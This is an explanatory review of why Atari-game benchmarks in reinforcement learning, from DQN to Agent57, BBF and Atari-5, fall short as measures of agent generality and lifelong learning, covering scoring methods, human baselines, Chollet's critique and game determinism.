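# Why Atari-style video game benchmarks fall short for measuring the generality and lifelong learning of reinforcement-learning agents

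## What the Atari benchmark is and what it was meant to measure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Since the early 2010s, researchers in the field have compared their programs on a shared set of video games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that lets a program play these games through an emulator and receive the screen and the score. Its developers offered it as a test of general competence, reasoning that if a program can learn dozens of dissimilar games without help specific to any of them, there is some reason to call it a general learner.

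### The basic terms

An *agent* is a program that observes, acts and learns from reward, and its *environment* is whatever it acts on. In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent observes the screen and acts by moving the paddle. After each action it receives a *reward*, a number equal to the points for any brick the ball has just knocked out, or zero if there was none. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions from what it has observed, and the agent learns by changing this rule to get more reward. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to end, and a *reset* returns the environment to a starting condition so that another episode can begin.

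The usual mathematical model of such a task is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, write it as four things: a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a transition rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $r(s, a, s')$. The word "Markov" means that the current state and action fix these probabilities, so that nothing further back in the history adds information. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives a probability to each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

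$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less.

In an MDP, the agent sees the state. Under *partial observability*, the current observation leaves out information about the state that matters for acting well. The formal version adds a set of observations $\Omega$ and a rule $O(o \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each observation, which is all the agent receives. As Castro (2025) explains in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, some optimal policy in an MDP needs only the current state, but under partial observability a policy that uses only the current observation is generally not optimal. The agent has to use memory or keep a running estimate of the state. For example, a single frame of Breakout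 shows where the ball is but not where it is heading.

### How a program plays an Atari game

The Atari 2600 is a very small computer. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012; journal version 2013) lists a 1.19-megahertz processor, 128 bytes of working memory and cartridges that typically hold 2 to 4 kilobytes of game code. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high. The joystick has nine positions, including the center, and the button can be pressed or not in each, which makes 18 actions. In many games some of these do nothing, and most software libraries now offer the agent only those that have an effect.

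The ALE sits between the agent and Stella, an open-source emulator of the console. At each step, the agent sends an action, which the ALE passes to Stella as a joystick movement. Stella computes the next frame, a sixtieth of a second of game time, and the ALE returns the new screen, the reward and a signal if the game has ended. The reward is typically the change in the game's score since the previous frame. An episode begins with a reset command and ends when the game does. A few games also need a cap on the number of frames. In Tennis, for example, an agent could otherwise play indefinitely by never serving.

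Atari is attractive as a benchmark in large part because Stella runs at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the speed of the console. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places Atari between toy grid-worlds and real robots, as complex enough to test perception, control and delayed reward but needing little enough computation to simulate for millions of steps.

Hardly any agent receives the frames as they come. Most work follows the processing that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, set out in 2015 for their agent DQN:

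1. *Frame skipping.* The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats that action in between. The agent therefore makes 15 decisions a second instead of 60.
2. *Pooling.* For each pixel the software keeps the higher of its values in two successive frames. The console could draw only a few moving objects at once, so some games show certain objects on even frames and others on odd ones, and pooling removes the flicker.
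3. *Shrinking.* The picture becomes grey and 84 by 84 pixels.
4. *Frame stacking.* The agent receives its last four pictures together. They span about a quarter of a second, enough to show which way a ball is moving.

Mnih and colleagues made two further changes during training only. They replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 because the scale of scores differs enormously between games, so the agent cannot tell a small reward from a large one. They also ended a training episode whenever the player lost a life. Castro varied the frame skip, the stack, the set of actions and the life-loss rule for DQN and found that these settings can change its scores a great deal. Two of four popular libraries end the episode on a lost life by default. Newer versions of the ALE also offer *sticky actions*, an option that makes the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action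 instead of the new one. Two published results for the same algorithm on the same game may therefore come from somewhat different tasks.

Researchers mostly use one of two training lengths. The long one is 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The short one, Atari 100K, allows 100,000 decisions on each of 26 games, which at four frames per decision is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes. Frame counts can be ambiguous. Mnih and colleagues describe their training as 50 million frames and also as around 38 days, which agree only if each counted frame stands for four game frames. *Go-Explore* (2019), a paper on games in which reward is hard to find, distinguishes "game frames" from "training frames" and warns that it can be difficult to know which one a reported number refers to.

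### The human-normalised score

A hundred points is a superb result in one Atari game and a poor one in another. To put games on one scale, researchers subtract what a random player scores and divide by the gap between a human and a random player:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

A score of 0 means the agent plays no better than random, and a score of 1, or 100%, means it matches the human. The human is usually the professional games tester whom Mnih and colleagues employed. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each, with the sound off. Some later researchers think this reference score is too low.

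Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, publish raw scores for their agent BBF that serve for a worked example. In Breakout a random player averages 1.7 points, the human 30.5 and BBF 370.6. BBF is 368.9 points above random and the human 28.8, and 368.9 divided by 28.8 is 12.81, or 1,281%. The same sum gives very different answers elsewhere:

| Game | Random | Human | BBF | Human-normalised score |
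|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 370.6 | 1,281% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 16.7 | 106% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 2,008.3 | 26% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 40.5 | 0.02% |

The 1,281% means only that BBF beat random play by nearly thirteen times as much as the tester did. The highest percentage an agent can reach depends on the game. For Skiing, *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) lists scores of −17,098.1 for random play, −4,336.9 for the human and −3,272 for the best possible run, so a perfect run scores 108%.

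The choice of average matters for the same reason. BBF's mean over the four games in the table is 353%, although it scores far below the human on two of them. Researchers therefore often report the median, or the *interquartile mean*, which pools the runs from all games, drops the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest. Badia and colleagues also use a capped score, which counts scores above 100% as 100% and scores below zero as zero. Its average reaches 100% only when the agent matches the human on every game.

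### What its makers claimed for it

Bellemare and colleagues open their paper with a longstanding goal of artificial intelligence: algorithms with "general competency in a variety of tasks and domains" that don't have to be tailored to each one. They also name lifelong learning, which they describe as learning a reusable, high-level understanding of the world from raw sensory data. They then ask how to test for such competence. They argue that a few adjustable problems are not enough, because researchers end up fitting their methods to the problems and because the results don't show how much expert effort it takes to move an algorithm to a new domain.

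Bellemare and colleagues argued that test domains should be varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent situations an agent might face in practice, and created by an independent party to avoid experimenter bias. This bias is the risk that researchers shape a test, knowingly or not, to suit their own methods. Atari seemed to meet all three criteria. Over 500 games were released for the console, including shooters, puzzles, sports and adventures, and their designers made them to challenge people, with no learning algorithm in mind. By contrast, Bellemare and colleagues point out, the research community supplied most of the problems in the field's competitions, and those problems tended to reflect what it was already working on.

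Because the games were designed independently of researchers, they also have oddities that a researcher would probably have left out. In Space Invaders, the invaders speed up nonlinearly as their number falls. A game of Atari Pong can easily last 10,000 time steps, compared with 200 to 1,000 in other Pong-like research problems.

The paper also set out a procedure for evaluating agents. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and then ran them on 50 others, drawn at random from 123 suitable titles. Ideally, they wrote, researchers would evaluate on the test games only once and change nothing afterwards. Testing on separate games immediately showed that one of their methods, which tried to pick out objects on the screen, did far worse on unseen games than on the five training games, where it had done reasonably well.

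The designers of an algorithm did not use the test games to develop it, but the agent still learned each test game from scratch for 5,000 episodes, then played 500 more with learning switched off. This is a sensible check on whether a learning method works outside the games its designers had looked at. It has little to do with lifelong learning, since nothing carries over from one game to the next and learning stops before measurement starts. Machado and colleagues, a group that included three of the four original authors, later recommended reporting scores at intervals during training, which they considered closer to the aim of an agent that keeps improving with experience. They also warned that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human player would take to be the point of the game.

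Bellemare and colleagues made modest claims for the benchmark. They called Atari games "far simpler" than modern ones and presented general skill at them as an achievable stepping stone. Once agents had that skill, researchers could move on to games for the Commodore 64, the Nintendo and later consoles.

### The record from DQN to BBF

The breakthrough came from the London company DeepMind. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), on the screens of seven games. It beat all earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three. The network takes in the stacked frames and outputs, for each action, an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the discounted reward that will follow. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring. Training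 nudges $Q(s, a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Successive frames are too alike to train on well in order, so DQN stores its recent experience and trains on random samples from it.

The 2015 version of DQN was tested on 49 games. It outscored earlier learning methods on 43 of them. On 29, it scored more than 75% of the human tester's score, which Mnih and colleagues counted as comparable to the tester. They trained a separate network for each game but kept the architecture, learning algorithm and settings the same, so the result showed that this shared method was general. The discount factor was 0.99, so a reward 100 decisions ahead, less than seven seconds of play, counted for about 37% of an immediate one. DQN still failed at games that call for longer plans, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

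Five years later Agent57, also from DeepMind, passed the human reference on all 57 games of what had become the standard set. Earlier agents had high average scores but failed completely on a few games. MuZero, for instance, had a human-normalized score of 27,469% on Beam Rider but did no better than random play on Venture. To address these failures, Badia and colleagues trained a family of policies, some of which earn an extra, internal reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. During training, a controller learns which policies to use on each game and how far ahead to look. Agent57 needed 5 billion frames to pass the human reference on 51 games and 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play, to pass it on Skiing. Badia and colleagues wrote that the result "by no means marks the end of Atari research", since data efficiency was poor and scores on some games were still far from the best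 possible.

BBF addressed the data problem, reaching an interquartile mean of 1.045 over the 26 games of Atari 100K after 100,000 decisions, just under two hours of play. Schwarzer and colleagues used a much larger network than DQN's, made eight learning updates for every decision, and periodically scrambled the network's weights partway, which seems to keep it from fitting too closely to its early experience. An earlier agent, EfficientZero, had already reached 1.020, though with far more computing power. These scores are human-level only in aggregate. BBF beats the tester on 12 of the 26 games and EfficientZero on 14, and at the time no agent matched the tester on all 26 without far more than two hours of data.

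### How researchers regard it now

After results like these, many in the field came to see the ALE as saturated. Castro, a co-author of the BBF paper, grants that this is hard to deny if the aim is only to show high performance. But he argues that nobody needed superhuman players of old video games, and that the benchmark was meant to produce methods that work elsewhere. He thinks it can still do so if researchers pay less attention to rankings and use it to study why an algorithm behaves as it does in each game.

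In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) describe the ALE as the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning and as "far from being solved". They argue that high scores often come from shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right action in training but that the task doesn't depend on. Agents frequently fail when someone trivially simplifies a game. They have rewritten more than 45 of the games so that others can change the rules and test for such failures.

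Meanwhile, researchers still use the Atari games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) takes BBF and its two hours of play as a starting point. *AtariBench* (2026) instead uses 20 of the games to test vision-language models, which take in both images and text, and pauses the game while the model chooses its next moves. Some researchers consider the benchmark finished and others consider it unsolved, based on the same results, so it remains unclear which conclusions about an agent follow from its scores.

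## Generality: what a score over many games shows

Researchers call an agent "general" for at least three different achievements, and it can manage one without the others:

- A *general method* is a learning algorithm that works on many games when researchers train it afresh on each.
- A *general player* is a single trained agent that can play many games.
- A *general learner* is an agent that learns unfamiliar games quickly, presumably because it can use what it already knows.

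The standard Atari procedure tests only whether a learning method is general. Mnih and colleagues trained a new DQN network for every game, and Badia and colleagues did the same with Agent57, so the claim that Agent57 beats the human reference on 57 games describes the results of 57 networks. The procedure doesn't test whether the network that learned Pong can play Breakout. The human tester was one person who played all the games after about two hours' practice at each, and was therefore a general player and probably a general learner too.

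Atari 100K comes closer to testing for a general learner because it allows only two hours of play per game. But the network starts each game with random weights, so a high score shows that the method learns quickly from scratch, not whether an agent that had already played 25 of the games would learn the 26th faster.

### From high scores to a general agent

To get from "this method scores highly on the Atari games" to "this is a general agent", one has to assume roughly the following:

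1. The games are a fair sample of some wider class of tasks.
2. The designers did not fit the method to these particular games.
3. The average score reflects performance across all the games.
4. The human reference stands for what people can do.
5. Skill at a game is evidence of an ability that extends beyond it.

Bellemare and colleagues drew their test games at random from a small pool of 123 titles. They started with the 381 games that Wikipedia listed in July 2012 and removed adult-themed games, prototypes and any game that lacked its own page, had no single-player mode or would not run in the emulator. A random draw justifies conclusions about the rest of the 123, but it gives no comparable reason to extend them to robotics, or even to games for later consoles.

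The games also overlap, so the suite contains fewer independent tests than its size suggests. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) collected the published scores of 62 algorithms and looked at which games' scores rose and fell together. The most closely correlated pair was Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, which have very similar rules and differ mainly in their graphics. Scores on ten games accounted for 80% of the variation in logarithmic scores across all 57.

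A more generous reading of those correlations is that some learning methods may be better all round. Chollet (2019) recounts in *On the Measure of Intelligence* how psychologists noticed that people's results on seemingly unrelated intelligence tests were correlated, which led Charles Spearman to propose a single factor of general intelligence. But the amount of training behind the best published Atari results grew more than a thousandfold between DQN and Agent57, and more training would raise scores on most games at once whether or not the method had improved, so the correlations alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

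### Tuning on the test

Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on one set of games and tested them on another. This exposed the weakness of DISCO, their object-detecting method, which would have looked respectable on the tuning games alone. On Asterix, a tuning game, DISCO scored 755, not far behind the other four methods, which scored 860 to 987. On Zaxxon, an unseen game, DISCO scored 70 and the best method scored 3,365. Over all 55 games, a simpler method based on the colours on the screen was significantly better than DISCO on 48 and significantly worse on 5.

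Castro reports that this separation has become less common, and that researchers now often tune and test agents on the same set of games. Tuning can decide which method wins, and he gives the agent SimPLe as an example. Its developers reported that on Atari 100K it beat Rainbow, which extends DQN with six improvements. Other researchers then tuned Rainbow properly for the short training time and found it significantly stronger than SimPLe.

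Even with a strict separation, the games would no longer be new to developers. Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. *System-centric* generalisation is the ability to handle situations that are new to the system. *Developer-aware* generalisation requires that they also be new to its developers, and so takes account of any knowledge the developers built in. An Atari agent starts each game with no experience of it, but its designers can learn what works from more than a decade of published results on the same games. Badia and colleagues designed Agent57 to fix failures on particular games in the test set. Chollet names the ALE among the test suites with this defect, because developers know all the tasks in advance and can prepare for them.

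### What the average conceals

The ranking of two methods can depend on which games go into the average. Castro trained DQN and Rainbow five times on each game and compared their interquartile means over several subsets of the suite. The ranking changed dramatically from one subset to another. Researchers often run only a few games to save computing time, and their selections differ widely. The 2013 DQN paper used seven games, a well-known successor used five of those seven, and another paper used three.

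To measure how informative small selections of games are, Aitchison and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts an algorithm's median human-normalised score over all 57 games from its scores on a few. The prediction was off by about 39% using the seven games of the 2013 paper, and by about 27% using Name This Game alone. Pong, which small selections often include, has almost no predictive power, probably because most algorithms reach its low maximum score.

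The choice of average also affects which agent ranks first. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, notes that Go-Explore, an agent built for games in which reward is hard to find, had the best mean of its time, helped by enormous scores on a few such games, but did badly at Breakout and Boxing. MuZero had the best median and a higher mean than Agent57, which had the best capped score. Fan adds that researchers can raise a median by tuning on the games whose scores lie near the middle.

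Bellemare and colleagues saw this problem in their own results, where one method looked far superior on the mean entirely because of one game, Zaxxon. They proposed plotting the *score distribution*, which shows the share of games on which the agent reaches each level of normalised score. The curve is harder to quote than a single number, but a group of failures shows up in it as a drop. Castro goes further, suggesting that researchers put less weight on aggregates and analyse results game by game.

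Algorithms that did well at Alien, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and River Raid tended to do worse at Skiing, with correlations of about −0.5. Aitchison and colleagues note that Skiing gives no score until the end of the run, and that an agent easily learns to race to the finish and ignore the penalties for missed flags. A researcher who tuned a method to raise its median score across games could have made it worse at Skiing without noticing.

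### Atari-5: a cheaper version of the same test

Aitchison and colleagues studied small selections of games because running all 57 is expensive. They estimate that a single run of Rainbow on the full set takes 13,680 hours on a graphics processor and costs up to about $36,000, and that a run of Agent57 costs up to about $110,000. Of the 17 algorithms for which the website Papers with Code listed full results, only one came from a group outside Google and DeepMind.

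Their reply to this cost is Atari-5, a set of five games chosen by calculation. They first put each human-normalised score $x$, in per cent, on a logarithmic scale so that the games with huge scores would not dominate:

$$\phi(x) = \log_{10}\bigl(1 + \max(0, x)\bigr)$$

They then predicted the median over the 57 games as a weighted sum of the scores on a subset $I$:

$$\phi(\text{median}) \approx \sum_{i \in I} c_i\,\phi(x_i)$$

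"Atari-5" tested every eligible set of five games, fitting the weights $c_i$ on some of the algorithms and checking the prediction on the others. The most accurate set was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. Its estimate is typically within about 10% of the true median and takes less than a tenth of the computation. For MuZero, the estimate is 2,091% and the true median is 2,041%. For Agent57, the estimate is 1,817% and the true median is 1,975%.

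They also tested Atari-5 on a paper that they had not used to fit the formula. Its estimates for the paper's four algorithms were off by 19% on average, all in the same direction, possibly because the paper had used different emulator settings. When scores were measured relative to the best algorithm, the error fell to about 7%. The estimates reversed the ranking of two of the four algorithms but did not change the paper's main finding.

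Atari-5 reduces the compute needed for the usual comparison but doesn't make it a better test of generality. It is designed to estimate the median score, so it misses whatever the median misses. Aitchison and colleagues prove that no score based on a subset can register every improvement, because two algorithms that tie on the five chosen games get the same result even if they differ on a sixth. The five games also poorly predict performance on the hard-exploration games, which Aitchison and colleagues recommend testing separately. The weights reflect how past algorithms behaved, so the correlations may not hold if researchers start designing methods to do well on these five games. Aitchison and colleagues try to limit this by setting aside three other games, Assault, Ms. Pac-Man and Yar's Revenge, for tuning.

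### Which human?

The first human scores for the benchmark were averages over five episodes played by someone who had never played an Atari 2600 game. Bellemare and colleagues offered them only as a rough indication. They warned that people often don't play for the highest score and bring prior knowledge that is hard to build into an agent. The professional tester used in 2015 set a higher standard, but still played far below the best human players.

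In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) looked up the human world records for 58 games. On the usual scale, where a human tester's score is 100%, the median record is about 4,400%, while the Rainbow agent's median was about 200%. They therefore proposed SABER, a set of test rules that uses the world record instead of the tester's score to normalise scores.

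SABER also drops the usual limit of 30 minutes per episode, since the record-holders had played for hours. Under these rules, the best agent that Toromanoff and colleagues tested, an improved Rainbow, had a median score of 3.1% after 200 million frames, which means that on half of the games it covered at most about 3% of the distance from random play to the record. It beat the record on four games.

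Fan extended the records to all 57 standard games and found that the leading algorithms had not beaten at least 35 of them. Agent57's mean on the record scale was nevertheless 126%, which again shows that a mean reveals little about individual games. Fan also wants to limit training to 200 million frames. By his calculation, Agent57's 100 billion frames amount to 52.7 years of continuous play, longer than the games have existed.

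These stricter measures have problems too. A world record is someone's best performance, while SABER takes an agent's average over 100 consecutive episodes. In Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies and its score grows with time, so a record there partly reflects how long someone kept playing. Fan would keep the 30-minute limit, partly because an agent can circle forever in Kangaroo. Some of the gap between agents and world records also comes from how researchers train the agents. Because the usual processing cuts every positive reward to 1, agents playing Bowling learn to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. Researchers also choose the measures, even if outsiders made the games, and on several of Fan's measures the leading agent is GDI, which Fan helped to develop.

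World records show that "superhuman" was a misleading word for most of the Atari results. They have less bearing on generality, because no record-holder had to be good at all 57 games. The records belong to specialists, so they are a reasonable comparison for networks trained separately on each game.

### Skill bought with practice

Chollet's objection would stand even if an agent broke every record. He argues that skill at a task depends heavily on prior knowledge and experience, so developers with unlimited amounts of either can give a system as much skill as they like. His example is a very simple program, a table that stores situations together with the right action for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. Its ability to generalise is slight and does not improve with more data. Yet with enough stored situations, it could "solve"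 any video game for which its developers can generate unlimited data.

Chollet thinks people tend to overlook this because they can soundly infer intelligence from skill in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have acquired the skill through a general ability to learn, but a chess program need not have any such ability. He concludes that a single task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to acquire a broad range of new skills. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that are difficult to generalise to. A test of intelligence has to control for what the system already knew and how much it practised, and its tasks must be new to both the system and its developers.

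His main evidence that practice can conceal a lack of flexibility comes from OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When the public could play against it, players who were not champions found, within days, ways to beat it reliably.

The table could not literally be built for Atari. Bellemare and colleagues calculate that 18 actions at 60 frames a second allow about $10^{75}$ sequences of play in a single second. An agent that scores well after 200 million frames must be generalising from the situations it has seen to similar ones. Chollet agrees that deep-learning systems can do this, which he calls *local generalisation*, but he objects that high scores give no evidence of anything more.

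Limiting practice partly answers the complaint. BBF trains on two hours of play, compared with decades for Agent57, and Chollet welcomes the growing interest in how efficiently agents use data. But giving a person and an agent equal playing time does not make the comparison fair. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that a person already knows to climb ladders and avoid skulls. The agent lacks that knowledge, but its designers have supplied settings that suit Atari games. Chollet's measure would require an estimate of both kinds of help, which the human-normalised score does not include.

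Critics have questioned both Chollet's definition of intelligence and the test he built on it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts such efficiency as one manifestation of it. The objection to Atari needs only this weaker claim. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) values the definition for moving attention from the results of training to the efficiency of the process. ARC-AGI, the series of abstract puzzles that Chollet started as a test of his idea, provides some support for this. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), systems with similar accuracy on the puzzles differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, which accuracy alone would not show.

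The puzzles themselves are easier to criticise. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence, and notes that ARC-AGI's creators keep substantial control over how the tasks are designed and revised. Atari's independently made games were supposed to prevent this kind of control. Chollet also mentions two competitions closer to Atari in form, the General Video Game AI competition and the Animal-AI Olympics, which score agents on games or tasks they have not seen. Both meet his demand for novelty, but their organisers have to produce or select the hidden tasks, which brings back the risk of experimenter bias.

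### One model for many games

In 2022, *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Zolna and colleagues) described Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. The same year, in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues trained one network to play up to 46 Atari games at close to human level. Both networks learned largely by predicting actions in recorded play. The Atari recordings came from agents trained separately on each game, so these specialists had already done the exploring. Lee and colleagues also held back a few games and found that their network could adapt to them quickly with some further training, a small step towards a general learner.

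The vision-language models in *AtariBench* are general in another way, because their developers built them for a wide range of uses and each model plays all 20 games without any training by the testers. The testers chose fast games that a person could understand from 30 seconds of play, which rules out games with sparse feedback or obscure scoring. Of the 20 games, 11 are shooters.

At each turn, the model receives the rules of the game, the meaning of each action, the current frame and a few clips of its recent moves and its scoring moves. It outputs a short explanation and one to ten actions, each lasting a tenth of a second. The game pauses while the model computes, so slow models are not penalized. Each model plays ten 30-second runs per game.

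Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among these models, and random play was consistently near the bottom. The absolute scores were low. In Breakout, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.5 points on a low reasoning setting, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.3. For 16 of the games, the testers could also run agents that others had trained by reinforcement learning on that game alone. These specialists came first in 14 of those games.

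To find out why the models struggled, the testers asked them separate questions about frames from the games. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 100% on what was visible, but only from 47% to 74% on which way things were moving. Newer models may already be better at judging motion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the testers used to analyse mistakes but not to play, answered 93% of the motion questions correctly. It also scored 93% over all the questions, compared with 86% for the best of the models that played.

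These results show how well models play a range of games, but they give little evidence of how well the models learn new ones. The prompt supplies the rules that a reinforcement-learning agent would have to discover, and a model has little time to improve in 30 seconds. The games also aren't new in Chollet's sense, because they are among the best-known video games ever made and the models may well have seen descriptions of them in training. Still, a model that plays 20 games passably has different strengths from a set of specialists that each play one game well, and a ranking by score doesn't capture that difference.

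### Castro's defence

Castro accepts much of the criticism of how researchers use Atari scores but does not conclude that they should abandon the games. He wants benchmarks to be well understood, diverse, free of experimenter bias and easy to extend, and argues that the ALE does well on all four counts.

Familiarity matters because other researchers have to judge the results. A reviewer is more likely to know what good play looks like in Breakout than in a benchmark about steering balloons through the stratosphere. The roughly 60 games vary in difficulty, how often they give reward, how complicated the screen is and how things move. Professional designers made them for people to enjoy. Reinforcement-learning researchers made many of the newer suites, and Castro considers the resulting experimenter bias a real drawback. Researchers who write both the task and its reward may make mistakes in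 the reward that an agent exploits, or build a world that happens to suit their methods.

Researchers can modify the original games to study something they don't cover, instead of building a new benchmark. Castro lists versions that hide part of the screen, give the agent a list of objects in place of pixels, allow several players, or replace the joystick's fixed positions with continuous movement. Another tool, HackAtari, changes the games' rules. The continuous version uses the same emulator as the original, so researchers can directly compare agents that use continuous movement with agents that use fixed positions. A new benchmark built to test a single ability wouldn't allow this comparison, and its designers might bias it towards the result they expected.

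Castro thinks the field's mistake is to reward high scores more than explanations of why an algorithm succeeds on one game and fails on another. He asks researchers to tune and test on separate games, look for patterns in the games where a method does better or worse, and check whether those patterns hold when the settings change. He disagrees with the suggestion that language models have made video games irrelevant, arguing that those models grew out of decades of research that nobody did with them in mind.

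The games' designers worked independently of the researchers, which helps keep the games themselves from favouring a method. But researchers still choose which games to run, how to process the screen, which average to report and which human to compare with, and each of these choices can favour a method. Castro's wish for well-understood benchmarks is also in tension with Chollet's for unfamiliar ones. The more researchers know about a game, the better they can explain an agent's behaviour in it, but the less the agent's score shows about how it would cope with a game nobody had prepared it for. This limitation is acceptable in Castro's programme because he uses the games for experiments on learning algorithms and does not need the average score to certify a general agent.

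## Difficulty that experimenters cannot set or measure

Researchers could learn a lot about an agent even from a well-known game if they could gradually make the game harder and see where the agent starts to fail. Atari games offer few ways to do this, and researchers have no agreed measure of how hard each game is.

### Hard for whom?

A game can be hard for people, hard for a particular algorithm, or hard in itself, meaning that any learner would need a lot of ability or experience to master it. Published Atari scores are evidence of the first two kinds of difficulty, and people and algorithms often struggle with different games. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) collected results for about 40 learning techniques from around a dozen papers. Every technique beat the human reference score in Krull, and none reached it in Alien, Asteroids,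 Bowling, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Ms. Pac-Man or Private Eye.

Which games are hard also depends on the algorithm. Machado and colleagues compared DQN with Sarsa(λ), an older learning rule that they ran on hand-designed screen features. After 200 million frames of Star Gunner, DQN averaged 39,270 points and Sarsa(λ) only 1,108, but in Frostbite Sarsa(λ) averaged 3,207 and DQN only 280. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, found a similar mismatch in simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole. Task scores based on how well randomly drawn policies did had a correlation of only 0.139 with scores based on how well trained agents did.

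Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo argue that generality only makes sense in relation to difficulty. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not be very general, but an ordinary calculator is, even though it fails on numbers too long for its display. By analogy, a general agent passes nearly every task up to some level of difficulty and fails above it. They group tasks by difficulty $h$, take the variance $\sigma_h^2$ of the agent's results within each group, and define generality as

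$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sum_h \sigma_h^2}.$$

An agent that does equally well on all tasks of the same difficulty has no variance within difficulty groups, so its generality is infinite. This can be true of a weak agent or a strong one, so interpreting generality also requires a measure of ability. Calculating generality requires a difficulty value for every task.

To find the level of difficulty at which an agent fails, a researcher would ideally vary difficulty alone, but two Atari games differ in many ways at once. If an agent plays Pong well and Private Eye badly, the cause could be the length of the game, the variety of screens, the rarity of reward or something else. A version of Private Eye with adjustable distances between rewards would help to separate these causes, but the game is a finished program without that setting. *Jelly Bean World* (Platanios, Saparov and Mitchell, 2020) lists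 Atari among the environments in which researchers can't modify the complexity of the task, and offers an adjustable grid world as an alternative.

Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) point out in *STORI* that many games get harder as the player advances. But the difficulty an agent faces depends on its own performance, since it has to play well to reach the harder stages. Two agents with different scores may therefore have faced different levels of difficulty in the same game.

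### Memorising a game

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and the ALE starts every game in the same state. Unless researchers add randomness, the same sequence of actions always produces the same game. An agent can therefore score well by carrying out a fixed list of actions whatever appears on the screen (an *open-loop* policy), instead of responding to what happens (a *closed-loop* policy).

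Some members of Machado's group wrote a program, the Brute, to exploit this. It stores every sequence of actions and screens it has tried as a branching tree that starts at the reset. After each episode, it works backwards along the path it has just played and updates its estimate of the value of each action $a$ after each history $h$:

$$\hat q(h,a) = r(h,a) + \gamma \max_b \hat q(h',b)$$

Here $h'$ is the history after the action, and actions the Brute has never tried count as minus infinity. Because the game always replays identically, a single try shows what an action leads to. The estimate can be too low if the Brute hasn't found the best continuation, but it is never too high. The Brute then replays the best path so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. It takes random actions less often at points it has already visited many times.

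In an early test, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. A high score in the deterministic version therefore doesn't show whether an agent has learned to play or has only learned a list of actions. The same games could still be hard for an agent that has to react to them.

The 2015 DQN paper tried to prevent memorisation by starting each episode with a random number of steps, up to 30, in which the agent does nothing. Machado and colleagues found this inadequate. The pause makes no difference in Freeway, and every game is still deterministic once play begins, so programs like the Brute still do well. Starting from random points in a human player's game has the same weakness.

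### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues instead added randomness throughout the episode. With sticky actions, the action $A_t$ that the emulator carries out on each frame is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the action the agent has just chosen, $a_{t-1}$ is the previous one, and the recommended value of $\varsigma$ is 0.25.

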